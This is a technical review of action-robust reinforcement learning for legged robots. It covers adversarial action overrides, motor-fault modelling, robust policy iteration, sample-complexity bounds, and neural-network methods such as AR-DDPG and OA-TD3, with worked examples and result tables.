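Their training method comes from *CaT* (2024), in which a violation may cut off all future reward. There, a four-legged robot climbed a 24 cm platform, almost its own height, while keeping its torques within the limit. With every constraint enforced rigidly from the start, the robot learned nothing because it could not explore without violating one.

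A torque threshold in the cost function has an effect only if it is below the simulator's clipping limit. If the simulator clips torque at 30 N·m and the cost counts executed torque above 30 N·m, the cost is always zero and the budget always appears to be satisfied.

A fault can make the executed torque differ from the commanded torque, so the constraint must specify which one it limits. With h = 0.5, a command of 20 N·m produces only 10 N·m at the joint. If the loss is in the gearbox, the motor windings still carry the current for 20 N·m and heat up accordingly, so a cost based on motor current gives better protection than one based on executed torque.

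### Translating a fault into α

An NR-MDP can represent a weakened motor if the adversary has an action b that produces the same torque:

(1 − α)a + αb = h·a

Solving for b gives

b = a(1 − (1 − h)/α)

The adversary's action must also lie between −1 and 1. At full command, a = 1, this requires (1 − h)/α to be at most 2, and smaller commands are easier to match. The adversary can therefore reproduce the fault at every command level if

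α ≥ (1 − h)/2

A 40 per cent loss (h = 0.6) requires α = 0.2, and a dead joint requires α = 0.5. At these values b = −a, so the adversary's action is always equal and opposite to the command.

The rule assumes that the adversary knows a, which is true if the policy uses one fixed action per state or if the adversary moves second. If the policy is random and the adversary cannot see the sampled action, it can reproduce the loss only by always playing 0, which requires α = 1 − h. A 40 per cent loss then requires α = 0.4, and a dead joint requires α = 1, which leaves the agent no control over the joint.

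A PR-MDP cannot reproduce a partial loss at any α below 1, because it sometimes executes the agent's full command. The action-adversarial MDP can reproduce one with an error bound of ε = 1 − h, which is twice the α that an NR-MDP needs for the same loss.

The same calculation works for the other maps. The table assumes an NR-MDP in which the adversary knows the command.

| Fault | Executed action | Smallest α that reproduces it at every command |
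|---|---|---|
| Partial loss | h·a | (1 − h)/2 |
| Dead joint | 0 | 0.5 |
| Range reduced to ±L | a, clipped to ±L | (1 − L)/2 |
| Output stuck at c | c | (1 + \|c\|)/2 |
| Constant bias c | a + c, clipped to ±1 | 1 |
| Delay | An earlier command | 1 |
| Locked joint | Whatever torque holds the angle | None |

The blend cannot represent a bias near the motor's limit unless α is 1. With a bias of c = 0.1 and a command of 0.9, the motor runs at its full torque of 1, but blending 0.9 with any adversarial action gives less than 1 when α is below 1. The action-adversarial MDP's bounded error is the natural model for a bias, with ε equal to the bias. The blend also fails to represent a delay when the policy reverses the command. If the last command was 1 and the new one is −1, a delayed motor still executes 1, but the blend cannot exceed 2α − 1.

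### One strength for each joint

An agent that commands full torque in an NR-MDP is sure of getting at least

(1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α

in the direction it wants. If the designer has set α by the rule for partial loss, this equals h. At α = 0.2 every joint keeps 60 per cent of its torque in the worst case. At α = 0.5 the assured torque is zero.

Suppose a designer wants to protect against one dead knee motor and sets α = 0.5 for the whole robot. The adversary can then cancel the torque in all twelve joints by choosing the opposite of the agent's action, so no deterministic policy can guarantee that the robot will even stand. A randomized policy could still do better in theory if the adversary didn't see the sampled actions, but a dead motor produces no torque whichever action is sampled.

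The remedy is to give each joint i its own strength:

executed action of joint i = (1 − αᵢ)aᵢ + αᵢbᵢ

With α = 0.5 at one knee and 0 elsewhere, the agent keeps eleven healthy joints and can learn to walk on three legs. Usually nobody knows in advance which joint will fail, so the policy has to cope with twelve such settings, one per joint. Faults in several joints at once add many more. Zhang and colleagues set each joint to full health or to h = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, which gives 5¹² combinations, about 244 million. They evaluated 1,840 of them per task, with between one and eight weak joints.

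### Lasting faults and a changing adversary

A guarantee at α = 0.2 on every joint covers a permanent 40 per cent loss in any or all of them, because an adversary that knows the command can reproduce each of these faults. The guarantee also covers attacks that a weak motor could not produce. A weak motor produces no torque when commanded to produce none, but the adversary can still push the joint with 0.2 of its rated torque, which is 6 N·m for a 30 N·m motor, and reverse the push at the next step. It can do this in all twelve joints at once and time the pushes for the moment when a foot leaves the ground. Protection against these attacks makes the policy more cautious than it would need to be for a weak knee.

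Restricting the adversary to one joint per step helps only partly, because it can still switch from the left knee to the right hip a fiftieth of a second later, while a real fault stays in the same joint. Modeling a persistent fault would require the adversary to choose the joint and severity once and keep them for the whole run. The uncertainty set would then no longer be rectangular, and solving state by state would give only a lower bound.

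A policy with memory can also estimate a lasting fault, but it cannot use past disturbances to predict the next one if an adversary makes a new choice at every step.

### Sampling faults in training

Most current work on legged robots samples faults at random in simulation instead of using an adversary. The designer has to decide which joints fail, when, and how badly.

In each 20-second episode, Gravina and colleagues introduce a fault in one random joint at a random moment, and the fault lasts until the episode ends. Each joint has its own fault level h, the fraction of torque it keeps during a fault, which starts at 0.25. If the robot tracks its commanded speed well enough with the faulty joint and does not fall, that joint's h drops by 0.0125 for the next episode. A joint therefore needs twenty successes to go from a quarter of its torque to none. Because the levels are separate, the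 hips can reach complete failure while the knees still have some torque.

Zhong and colleagues use a fixed timetable in FT-WBC. A faulty episode weakens all three joints of one leg with probability 0.95. The factor h for a weakened joint comes from the range 0 to 0.25, but uniform draws from this range rarely produce a nearly dead leg. If "nearly dead" means h below 0.025, one joint qualifies in one draw out of ten, and three independent joints qualify together in one out of a thousand. The schedule therefore reserves a growing share of the draws for nearly complete loss:

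share at iteration t = 0.3 × min(t / 5,000, 1)

Over the 80,000 iterations, the share reaches 15 per cent at iteration 2,500 and stays at 30 per cent from iteration 5,000 onwards. The arm stays fixed for the first 10,000 iterations, so the share is already at its maximum when the arm starts to move.

By the rule above, these faults correspond to α between 0.375 and 0.5 in the joints of one leg. They do not include milder losses, such as a motor at h = 0.6, which lies between the healthy robot and the weakest quarter of the range. Zhong and colleagues measured survival only at h = 0.1 and h = 0. The policy may well handle milder losses, but a buyer whose motors weaken gradually would want to see this tested.

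Faults can also be represented by class, without a measure of severity. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, count a leg as failed when at least one of its joints has a fault. They evaluate four cases: no failure, one front leg, one hind leg and both hind legs. They use left–right symmetry to cover the mirror-image cases. These classes suit faults that require large changes of behaviour, since a robot that has lost both hind legs has to drag its body. But they don't distinguish a leg with one faulty joint from a leg with three.

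Training on randomly sampled faults optimises average performance, so the mix of faults determines which failures the policy can handle poorly with little effect on that average. With completely dead joints, FT-WBC kept the simulated robot from falling in 80.8 per cent of trials on average across six joints. The rate was 89.8 per cent for the rear-right hip and 67.2 per cent for the front-left calf, so an adversary free to choose the joint would always choose the calf.

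## Computing a robust policy exactly in small problems

Training on sampled faults gives good average behaviour but doesn't guarantee worst-case performance. When a problem has few enough states and actions to list in a table, a computer can find the policy with the best worst-case performance and calculate that performance exactly. Walking robots have too many states and actions for this. The exact solution is still useful because neural-network methods try to approximate it, so a designer can test them on a toy problem with a known answer.

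### The Bellman equation for overrides

In a PR-MDP, the value of a state splits into one term for each player. The equation for this split is the action-robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

If the task has a fixed number of steps, one can solve the equation backwards. At the last step Q(s, a) is the immediate reward, and at each earlier step it also includes the expected value of the next state. This works because the adversary can do its worst in every possible next state at once, without having to accept less damage in one state to do more in another. Judging a finished controller requires the equation for a fixed policy, which Liu and colleagues also give. It replaces the maximum with the policy's own average of Q and keeps the minimum.

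A two-step example illustrates both. At the start, a robot chooses an edge path or an inland path. On the edge path, it can keep walking for a reward of 1 or step off for a reward of 0. The inland path gives a reward of 0.95 whatever the robot does. There is no discounting.

On the edge, the agent keeps walking and the adversary steps off, so the value is (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0 = 1 − α. Inland, the value is 0.95. The robust policy therefore goes inland once α exceeds 0.05, while the nominal policy, computed for α = 0, takes the edge. The adversary may also override the first choice, and the guarantees below account for this possibility.

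| α | Guarantee if the agent picks the edge | Guarantee if it picks inland | Worst override at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.979 | 0.95 | Inland |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.945 | Edge |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | Edge |

The policy switches abruptly at α = 0.05, but a small error in α does little harm there. Taking the wrong path at α = 0.04 or 0.06 loses about 0.01.

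For a task without a fixed end, value iteration starts from any guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly. Each sweep over the states reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. A sweep takes hardly more computation than in an ordinary MDP, because both compute every Q value and the robust version only has to find the lowest as well as the highest. Robust MDPs in general take more computation. For most common uncertainty sets, each state requires solving a separate convex optimization problem, according to *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025).

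A tester can use the same method to find the worst adversary for a finished policy, because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP once the policy is fixed. However, an adversary computed from approximate values may do noticeably less damage than the true worst one. Grand-Clément bounds the shortfall by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the values, a factor of 198 at γ = 0.99. To be sure of a stress test within 0.01 of the worst case, the tester needs values accurate to about 0.00005.

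### Policy iteration against an adversary

Policy iteration improves whole policies instead of values. Tessler and colleagues proposed a version for PR-MDPs, Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI), which starts from any adversary policy and repeats two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. The overrides are now part of the dynamics, so any solver for ordinary MDPs will do.
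2. Compute Q for the resulting pair of policies, and let the adversary switch in every state to the action with the lowest Q.

The algorithm stops when the adversary's policy no longer changes. The run below is for the edge example at α = 0.1. It starts from a harmless adversary that overrides the first choice with "inland" and walks on when it gets control at the edge.

| Round | Adversary at the start | Adversary on the edge | Agent's best reply | Computed value | True guarantee of that reply |
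|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inland | Walks on | Edge | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Inland | Steps off | Inland | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| 3 | Edge | Steps off | Inland | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Tessler and colleagues prove that the computed value always falls towards the answer from above. In each round, this value is the agent's score against one adversary, which may not be the worst. Stopping after the first round would give a value of 0.995 for a policy that guarantees only 0.9.

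Soft PR-PI changes only the second stage. The adversary no longer jumps to its new policy but moves a fraction η of the way:

new adversary = (1 − η) × old adversary + η × lowest-Q policy

The soft version is meant to work with gradients. A plain gradient step on a table of probabilities can produce negative numbers or a sum other than 1, but a mixture of two valid policies is always valid. The soft version therefore finds the valid policy that lies furthest in the direction in which the agent's value falls, and mixes some of it into the current policy. This is a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimization method. Tessler and colleagues show that the policy it finds is exactly the lowest-Q policy of the hard version, so the two algorithms coincide when η = 1.

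With η = 0.1 in the example, the adversary's probability of stepping off at the edge is 0.1 after one update, 0.19 after two and 0.52 after seven. The agent prefers the edge as long as that probability is below 0.5, so its policy stays the same for six updates and switches paths completely after the seventh. Tessler and colleagues expected small steps to make the algorithm less sensitive to errors in the values, but warned that a small change in the adversary can change the agent's policy greatly. They left the analysis of such errors to future work.

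### How fast it converges

The value after each round satisfies

new error ≤ (1 − η + γη) × old error

where the error is the largest difference from the true value in any state. The factor has two parts because the new adversary is a mixture. A fraction 1 − η of it is the old adversary, for which the argument promises no improvement. The remaining fraction η is the lowest-Q policy, for which the error shrinks by γ, as in value iteration.

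With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the factor is 0.99, and halving the error takes about 69 rounds. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999, and it takes about 693. The number of rounds needed to halve the error is approximately 0.69 / (η(1 − γ)), so a step size ten times smaller requires ten times as many rounds. At γ = 0.97, the value Gravina and colleagues used for Kyon, halving the error takes about 23 rounds with η = 1.

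These are upper limits, and each round of policy iteration includes solving a whole MDP. The example needed three rounds. Theory gives a reason to expect far fewer rounds than the factor suggests. If the coin is tossed before anyone chooses an action, only the winner has to choose, so a PR-MDP becomes a game in which the players move one at a time. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that policy iteration solves such games exactly in strongly polynomial time when there are finitely many actions and the discount factor is fixed. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most as a power of the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves the same for robust MDPs in which the adversary may shift each transition probability by a limited amount.

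### Why the NR-MDP is harder

The value of an NR-MDP does not split into a separate term for each player, so which adversary action has the lowest Q depends on the agent's action.

Running PR-PI anyway can make the policies cycle forever, as happens with the earlier reward |x| at α = 0.1. When the agent commands 1, the adversary's best reply is −1. The agent's best reply to −1 is to command −1 too, which executes −1 and earns 1. The adversary then switches to 1, the agent does the same, and the cycle repeats. The computed value is 1 after every reply by the agent, though the value of the game is 0.9.

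Tessler and colleagues therefore replace the second stage with a one-step min-max problem. The adversary chooses its action, or its probabilities over actions, to minimise the score that the agent's best reply can achieve. In the example, the best reply to any fixed b earns 0.9 + 0.1|b|, so the adversary picks b = 0 and the value is immediately correct. With this change, the error shrinks by a factor of γ per round, as in the PR-MDP.

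Against b = 0, commanding 1 and commanding −1 both earn 0.9, and a solver for ordinary MDPs will return one or the other. Either command guarantees only 0.8, whereas the coin toss between them guarantees 0.9. The designer must therefore take the agent's half of the min-max solution rather than any best reply to the final adversary. In a PR-MDP any best reply to the final adversary will do, because the agent maximises Q whatever the adversary plays at that step.

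The min-max problem also takes more computation. With 100 possible actions on each side, a PR-MDP needs 100 values of Q per state, while an NR-MDP needs a table of up to 10,000 values and a linear program to solve it. If the adversary sees the command, the linear program is unnecessary, but each candidate a still requires a search for the worst b. Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, argue that for small α the worst b lies approximately at a corner of the box of allowed actions. That leaves 2^N candidates for N motors, or 8 for three motors and 4,096 for twelve.

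Nie and colleagues do without a stored adversary policy in their model with bounded errors. Their evaluation step takes the minimum over errors inside the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of the average of Q(next state, a′ + δ) ]

Here a′ is the policy's next action. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value under the worst errors. The improvement step is still a max-min problem, as in an NR-MDP.

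### Learning when the dynamics are unknown

PR-PI needs the rewards and transition probabilities as inputs. Liu and colleagues' Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC) algorithm learns them from experience. It handles tasks of H steps with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, repeated for K episodes.

For every step, state and action, the algorithm keeps two estimates of Q. The optimistic one, Q⁺, starts at the most that the remaining steps could pay. The pessimistic one, Q⁻, starts at 0. Each episode then goes as follows:

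1. In each state, the agent proposes the action with the highest Q⁺ and the simulated adversary the action with the lowest Q⁻. The program executes the adversary's proposal with probability α and the agent's otherwise.
2. It records the reward and the next state, and updates its average reward and its estimated transition probabilities for the executed action.
3. It works backwards from the last step through the action-robust Bellman equation with these estimates, adding a margin to get Q⁺ and subtracting the same margin to get Q⁻.

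The margin shrinks as visits accumulate. An untried action keeps a high Q⁺ and a low Q⁻, so the agent tries it in case it is good and the adversary tries it in case it is harmful. If the action turns out not to be good, Q⁺ drops and the agent switches to another.

The same recursion gives an upper value V⁺ and a lower value V⁻ for the starting state. Liu and colleagues set the margins so that, with high probability,

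V⁺ ≥ best possible guarantee ≥ guarantee of the current policy ≥ V⁻

This pair of bounds is the certificate. In the edge example at α = 0.1, a certificate from 0.93 to 0.95 would mean that the policy earns at least 0.93 on average under the worst overrides, and that no policy can guarantee more than 0.95. The algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest certificate it has seen. The simulated adversary is also learning and may not yet be the worst one. The proof has to account for this, so V⁻ comes from pessimistic estimates instead of training scores.

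A certificate holds for the simulator and the α used in training. Learning on a real machine would also require taking a deliberately harmful action on a fraction α of the steps, so the method should be used in simulation.

### How much experience it needs

Regret is the total shortfall, over all K episodes, between the best possible guarantee and the guarantees of the policies the algorithm actually used. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues bound it by

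√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

and the number of episodes needed to come within a gap g of the best guarantee by

SAH³/g² + S²AH³/g

For large K the first term of the regret dominates, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall.

Liu and colleagues call their result near-optimal because at α = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, for which earlier work had proved that no algorithm can do better than √(SAH³K) or SAH³/g². An algorithm that works for every α therefore cannot beat those limits either. The journal version concludes that action robustness comes "without additional complexity costs". The argument applies to the dependence on S, A, H and K, but not on α. At α = 1, for example, the agent never acts, so all policies are equally good and the regret is zero without any learning.

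General algorithms for two-player games can also solve a PR-MDP, but one algorithm's bound on the number of episodes is larger by a factor of A, and another's by a factor of H². The first algorithm has to learn about every pair of actions. This is unnecessary in a PR-MDP because the next state depends only on the action executed, so both players can learn from the same observation.

Liu and colleagues also give a version called AR-UCBH, which saves memory by not storing transition probabilities. It updates only the states it visits, and it changes its policy in a state only if the pessimistic value improves. The leading term of its bound is SAH⁵/g², which is larger than that of the version that stores the probabilities by a factor of H², or 10,000 for a task of 100 steps.

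### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on two small problems with H = 100 and α = 0.2 in training. The first is cliff walking on a 4 by 12 grid. The start and goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with a cliff between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The second is an inverted pendulum on a cart, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pendulum stays upright.

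In the tests, an override replaced the policy's action with probability p, for several values of p. The override was either a random action or a fixed one, which was a step down on the grid and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left on the cart. The plotted reward curves are averages over 100 runs. Overall, ARRLC earned much more than ORLC, a similar algorithm that ignores overrides. It also converged faster than robust TD, an earlier learning rule that has no bound on the experience it needs. On one processor core, 100 episodes of training took about 5 seconds for the cliff and 22 for the pendulum.

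The nominal policy does badly on the cliff because it takes the shortest route, where ten of the 13 moves start from cells directly above the drop. If each move has a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a downward step, the chance of making all ten safely is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A route one row higher adds only two moves, and a single override there does not cause a fall.

The experiments say little about the bounds, because the bounds only become informative at far larger scales. With 48 cells and four moves, the first term of the regret overtakes the second after roughly S³AH³ episodes, or 440 billion. At 5 seconds per 100 episodes that would take 700 years. (Liu and colleagues say the leading term of the episode count dominates for gaps up to H/S, but the bound as printed gives 1/S.)

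The certificates have a similar problem. One term of the printed margin is (24H² + 7H + 7)ι/(3n), where n is the number of visits and ι is a logarithm. For this grid, with 100,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance of error, ι is about 25. Until an action has about 20,000 visits at a given step, this term alone exceeds 100, the maximum total reward in an episode after scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Estimating the dynamics first and then solving the Bellman equation directly is a better way to get a usable certificate on a problem of this size.

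### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Later theory has mostly dealt with uncertain transition probabilities rather than overrides. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) considers models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of the normal one. For such sets, it is the first work to match the sample complexity of ordinary learning, but only when the allowed divergence is below (1 − γ)² and below the smallest transition probability. At γ = 0.99 the first limit is 0.0001. ARRLC's bound has no such restriction on α.

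The two kinds of set also protect against different things. A model at finite divergence from the normal one can change how likely an outcome is, but cannot add an outcome that the commanded action never produces. On the cliff grid, every move is deterministic, so the divergence set contains only the normal model and offers no protection. The override set includes models in which an override sends the player over the edge.

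A robot has too many states for a table, so the dependence on S matters more in practice than the exact power of H. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) removes the dependence on S for uncertain transitions. Its regret bound depends instead on the complexity of the functions used to represent Q, and in the linear case on the number of features.

Other work does not require the learner to see its opponent's actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) criticises an earlier bound for games that does require this, calling the assumption unnatural. ARRLC avoids the problem only because its adversary is part of the program. In the newer framework, each action leads to a set of possible outcome distributions, and the learner considers many such models at once. If its regret is low on all of them, it earns at least about the best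 guarantee among the models that fit the real environment. In the case of overrides, a learner prepared for any α up to 0.2 would eventually earn the guarantee for 0.02 if that were the true rate, whereas ARRLC plans for the α it was given.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) presents RHC-UCRL, the closest successor to ARRLC for continuous states. It assumes the next state is an unknown function of the state, the agent's action and the adversary's action, plus noise. An NR-MDP fits this description if both players are restricted to fixed actions. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the data and keeps every function within the model's error bars as a candidate. It chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable candidate and the adversary's under the least favourable. It can also handle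 a cost limit. The min-max problem inside each episode is hard to solve directly, so the experiments use an approximation.

Under suitable conditions on the model, the average regret per episode goes to zero. But the regret bound contains a factor C^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C grows with how strongly the next state responds to changes in the current state and actions. If a small difference in state persists from one step to the next, C is at least 2, so for a task of 100 steps the factor is at least 10³⁰.

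## Training a neural-network policy against an action adversary

When there are too many states to list in a table, deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which interpolate between the states in their training data. In 2019 Tessler and colleagues adapted soft policy iteration to neural networks by modifying deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains an actor, which outputs one action for each state, and a critic, which estimates Q, the total future reward after a given action. It adjusts the actor in the direction given by the slope of the critic with respect to the action.

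### The AR-DDPG loop

Action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) adds a third network, the adversary, which also outputs one action per state. There is still only one critic. It estimates Q for the joint policy, meaning whatever the machine executes when both networks play. Training repeats these steps:

1. Both networks propose an action. The program combines the two by the PR-MDP or NR-MDP rule, adds exploration noise and executes the result in the simulator.
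2. It stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a buffer.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the actor and the critic. It does this N times.
4. It draws another batch and updates the adversary once.

The critic learns by moving Q(s, a) towards a target y. If a′ and b′ are the two proposals in the next state s′, the targets are

PR-MDP: y = r + γ[ (1 − α) Q(s′, a′) + α Q(s′, b′) ]

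NR-MDP: y = r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α)a′ + αb′)

Slowly changing copies of the networks supply the values on the right-hand side, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. The published pseudocode omits the term −Q(s, a) from the critic loss.

Write μ(s) for the actor's action and μ̄(s) for the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues derive the gradients of the return J with respect to the weights of each network:

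actor: (1 − α) E[ ∇μ(s) ∇Q(s, a) ]

adversary: α E[ ∇μ̄(s) ∇Q(s, b) ]

Here ∇μ is the gradient of the action with respect to the weights, and ∇Q is the gradient of Q with respect to the action. The actor updates its weights by gradient ascent, and the adversary updates its weights by gradient descent.

In a PR-MDP, each player uses the slope of Q at its own proposed action, so a = μ(s) and b = μ̄(s). The actor's update is then the ordinary DDPG update multiplied by 1 − α, and the adversary affects it only through Q. In an NR-MDP, both players use the slope at the blended action, so they push that action in opposite directions. At α = 0.1, the actor's push is nine times as strong as the adversary's.

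That imbalance can make an NR-MDP run settle on a less robust policy than it started with. For example, with reward −x² and α = 0.1, the best command is 0. If the actor starts there and the adversary starts at 0.5, the executed action is 0.05. When each player takes one plain gradient step per update, the actor cancels the push before the adversary has moved noticeably. Training settles with the adversary still near 0.5, the actor near −0.056 and the reward at its maximum of 0. A new adversary that plays −1 against this actor lowers the reward to −0.023, whereas the original command of 0 would have guaranteed at least −0.01.

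### The guarantees that no longer hold

The convergence proof for soft policy iteration assumes a finite set of states, exact values, and an agent that finds its best reply to each adversary before the adversary is updated. AR-DDPG meets none of these conditions. Its critic only approximates the values, and its agent takes N gradient steps instead of finding the best reply, because it is hard to tell when a network has converged. Tessler and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic.

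Training has even less theoretical support for an NR-MDP. The exact algorithm requires a min-max solution in every state, which a gradient step on the adversary does not provide, and a deterministic actor cannot represent a policy that must randomize. Training does not produce anything like ARRLC's certificates in either model. The training return measures performance against one particular adversary, and how far that adversary is from the worst one is unknown.

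### The Hopper ablation of 2019

Tessler and colleagues tuned AR-DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motors. They tried α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. For exploration, they compared no added noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise (which drifts gradually from step to step) and noise on the network weights. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and scored each final policy over 100 episodes.

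The PR version behaved predictably. It did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side. The NR version often did about as well, but a slight change of settings could change its performance radically, and no pattern emerged. They settled on α = 0.1 for both, with weight noise and ten actor updates per adversary update for PR, and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and a one-to-one ratio for NR. (One-to-one does not appear in their list of tested ratios.)

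These scores come from episodes without an adversary, on robots whose mass differed from the training value. An α of 0.1 to 0.15 was therefore best for that test on that robot, but this is little evidence of which α best prepares a policy for overrides. Even without exploration noise, the PR version beat the best ordinary DDPG. This result did not depend on a fine choice of settings, and it suggests that the overrides themselves made the robot explore.

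Tessler and colleagues then used the same settings on other simulated robots. Most of the robust policies beat DDPG, even with no perturbation. They suggested that the PR version might have failed to balance a pole because the adversary was too strong or because settings tuned on Hopper did not suit a pendulum. They did not run the pendulum with a smaller α to distinguish between the two explanations.

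Another test removed the adversary from the simulator but kept it in the updates. The actor alone collected the data, while the critic's target still included both players. This made little difference to the NR version, so most of the benefit came from the target. The PR version lost its advantage, probably because a PR adversary chooses actions far from the actor's, and a critic trained without data on such actions has to extrapolate their values. An NR blend at α = 0.1 stays close to the actor's own action.

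They also reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary took several steps for each step of the actor. In theory, the order of maximization and minimization makes no difference in a PR-MDP, because max-min equals min-max, but performance dropped when the ratio was reversed. Both versions ran for the same total number of steps, so the reversed one also gave the actor fewer updates, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a stronger adversary from the effect of less actor training.

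### Searching for the worst action instead of learning it

An adversary network needs training data and can fall behind the actor. The alternative is to compute a harmful action from scratch at every step. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) did this for a simulated lunar lander in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*. Their program takes the action the policy has drawn and shifts it towards actions the policy gives low probability, until it stops changing. It then scales the shift to fit a budget. They trained seven landers for each of two ways of measuring the budget, over 15,000 episodes.

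When the budget limited the sum of the shifts, the attack cut an ordinary lander's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74, while the robust lander scored 2.21 without the attack and 2.39 with it. Under the other budget, which allows the attack to spread more evenly over both engines, the robust lander scored only 1.74 without the attack, compared with 2.21 for the ordinary one.

This attack is weak because it treats an unlikely action as a harmful one. A policy that always turns left around an obstacle gives turning right a low probability, though right may be just as good. To find harmful actions, the search needs an estimate of how much each action would hurt performance over the rest of the run.

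Nie and colleagues train a critic, Q_adv, for that purpose. Their optimal adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI) uses the Bellman equation for bounded errors, so the critic's target includes the worst error δ at the next step. In the exact version, a policy improvement step never lowers the value of any state.

The worst δ has no formula when Q_adv is a neural network, so the program searches for it by projected gradient descent. It repeats the following step K times, with K between 15 and 20:

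δ ← clip( δ − (ε/K) · sign(slope of Q_adv at μ(s) + δ), −ε, ε )

At each step, each component of δ moves by ε/K in the direction that lowers Q_adv. The published formula has a plus sign, which would find the most helpful error. A search that starts from δ = 0 needs all K steps to reach the limit, so it reaches a corner only if none of the slopes change sign on the way. It can also stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one.

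Nie and colleagues built this into two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and TD3, to produce OA-PPO and OA-TD3. PPO trains stochastic policies on fresh data and limits how much each update can change them. TD3, a successor to DDPG, has two ordinary critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating values.

OA-TD3 keeps the ordinary critics next to Q_adv, and the actor maximises a weighted sum:

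ω Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ)

The experiments used values of ω between 0.4 and 0.6, tuned for each task. So the policy is a compromise between normal and worst-case performance, but the convergence proof covers only the worst case.

The two terms can push the weights in conflicting directions. Suppose the gradient for normal performance is (4, 1) and the one for robustness is (−1, 1). Their average, (1.5, 1), has a negative dot product with the second gradient, so a small step along it would make the policy less robust. OA-TD3 uses gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example this leaves (2.5, 2.5) and about (−0.29, 1.18), and a small step along their average improves both objectives. When the gradients don't conflict, OA-TD3 leaves them unchanged.

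During training, OA-TD3 collects ordinary experience with exploration noise and uses the adversary only in the critic's target, as in the test in which Tessler and colleagues removed the adversary from the simulator. The critic therefore has to estimate the value of actions that are rare in its training data. On Hopper, the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and ε is 0.2. The noise shifts a single motor by 0.2 or more in a given direction on about one step in 44, and does so for all three motors at once on about one step in 84,000. Data from earlier versions of the policy supply some of the missing actions.

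### How well the search works

Nie and colleagues trained every method with at least ten seeds. They then trained a new Q_adv for each finished policy and used it to attack that policy. The table gives the average return without an attack before the slash and under this attack after it. For the adversary network, they ran both the PR and NR versions of the 2019 method and reported whichever scored higher in each test.

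| Robot | Ordinary TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | Adversary network | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every row, with and without the attack. On Walker2d, however, its leads under attack over random noise and the adversary network are within the reported uncertainty of about 300 either way. On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 keeps 27 per cent of its normal return under attack and ordinary TD3 keeps 30 per cent, so OA-TD3's higher score under attack comes from a better gait to begin with.

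The adversary network does very badly on Ant and HalfCheetah, even with no attack. It comes closest to ordinary TD3 on Hopper, the robot on which Tessler and colleagues tuned its settings. Nie and colleagues used those recommended settings on every robot, so the poor results may be due to the tuning as much as the method. The recommended α of 0.1 was also small for the test, since the attack on Walker2d could shift each motor by 0.2, twice as much as an NR adversary with that α could.

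With PPO the gains under attack were clearer, with scores rising from 1473 to 2575 on Hopper and from −114 to 523 on Ant. Gradient surgery mattered most on Hopper, where removing it lowered OA-TD3's score from 3618 to 3073 in normal operation and from 2554 to 1025 under an attack that uses an ordinary critic.

For a designer, the most useful result may be how quickly protection fades as the attack grows. Nie and colleagues trained Walker2d at ε = 0.2 and attacked it at several strengths:

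| ε in the attack | Ordinary TD3 | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2492 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

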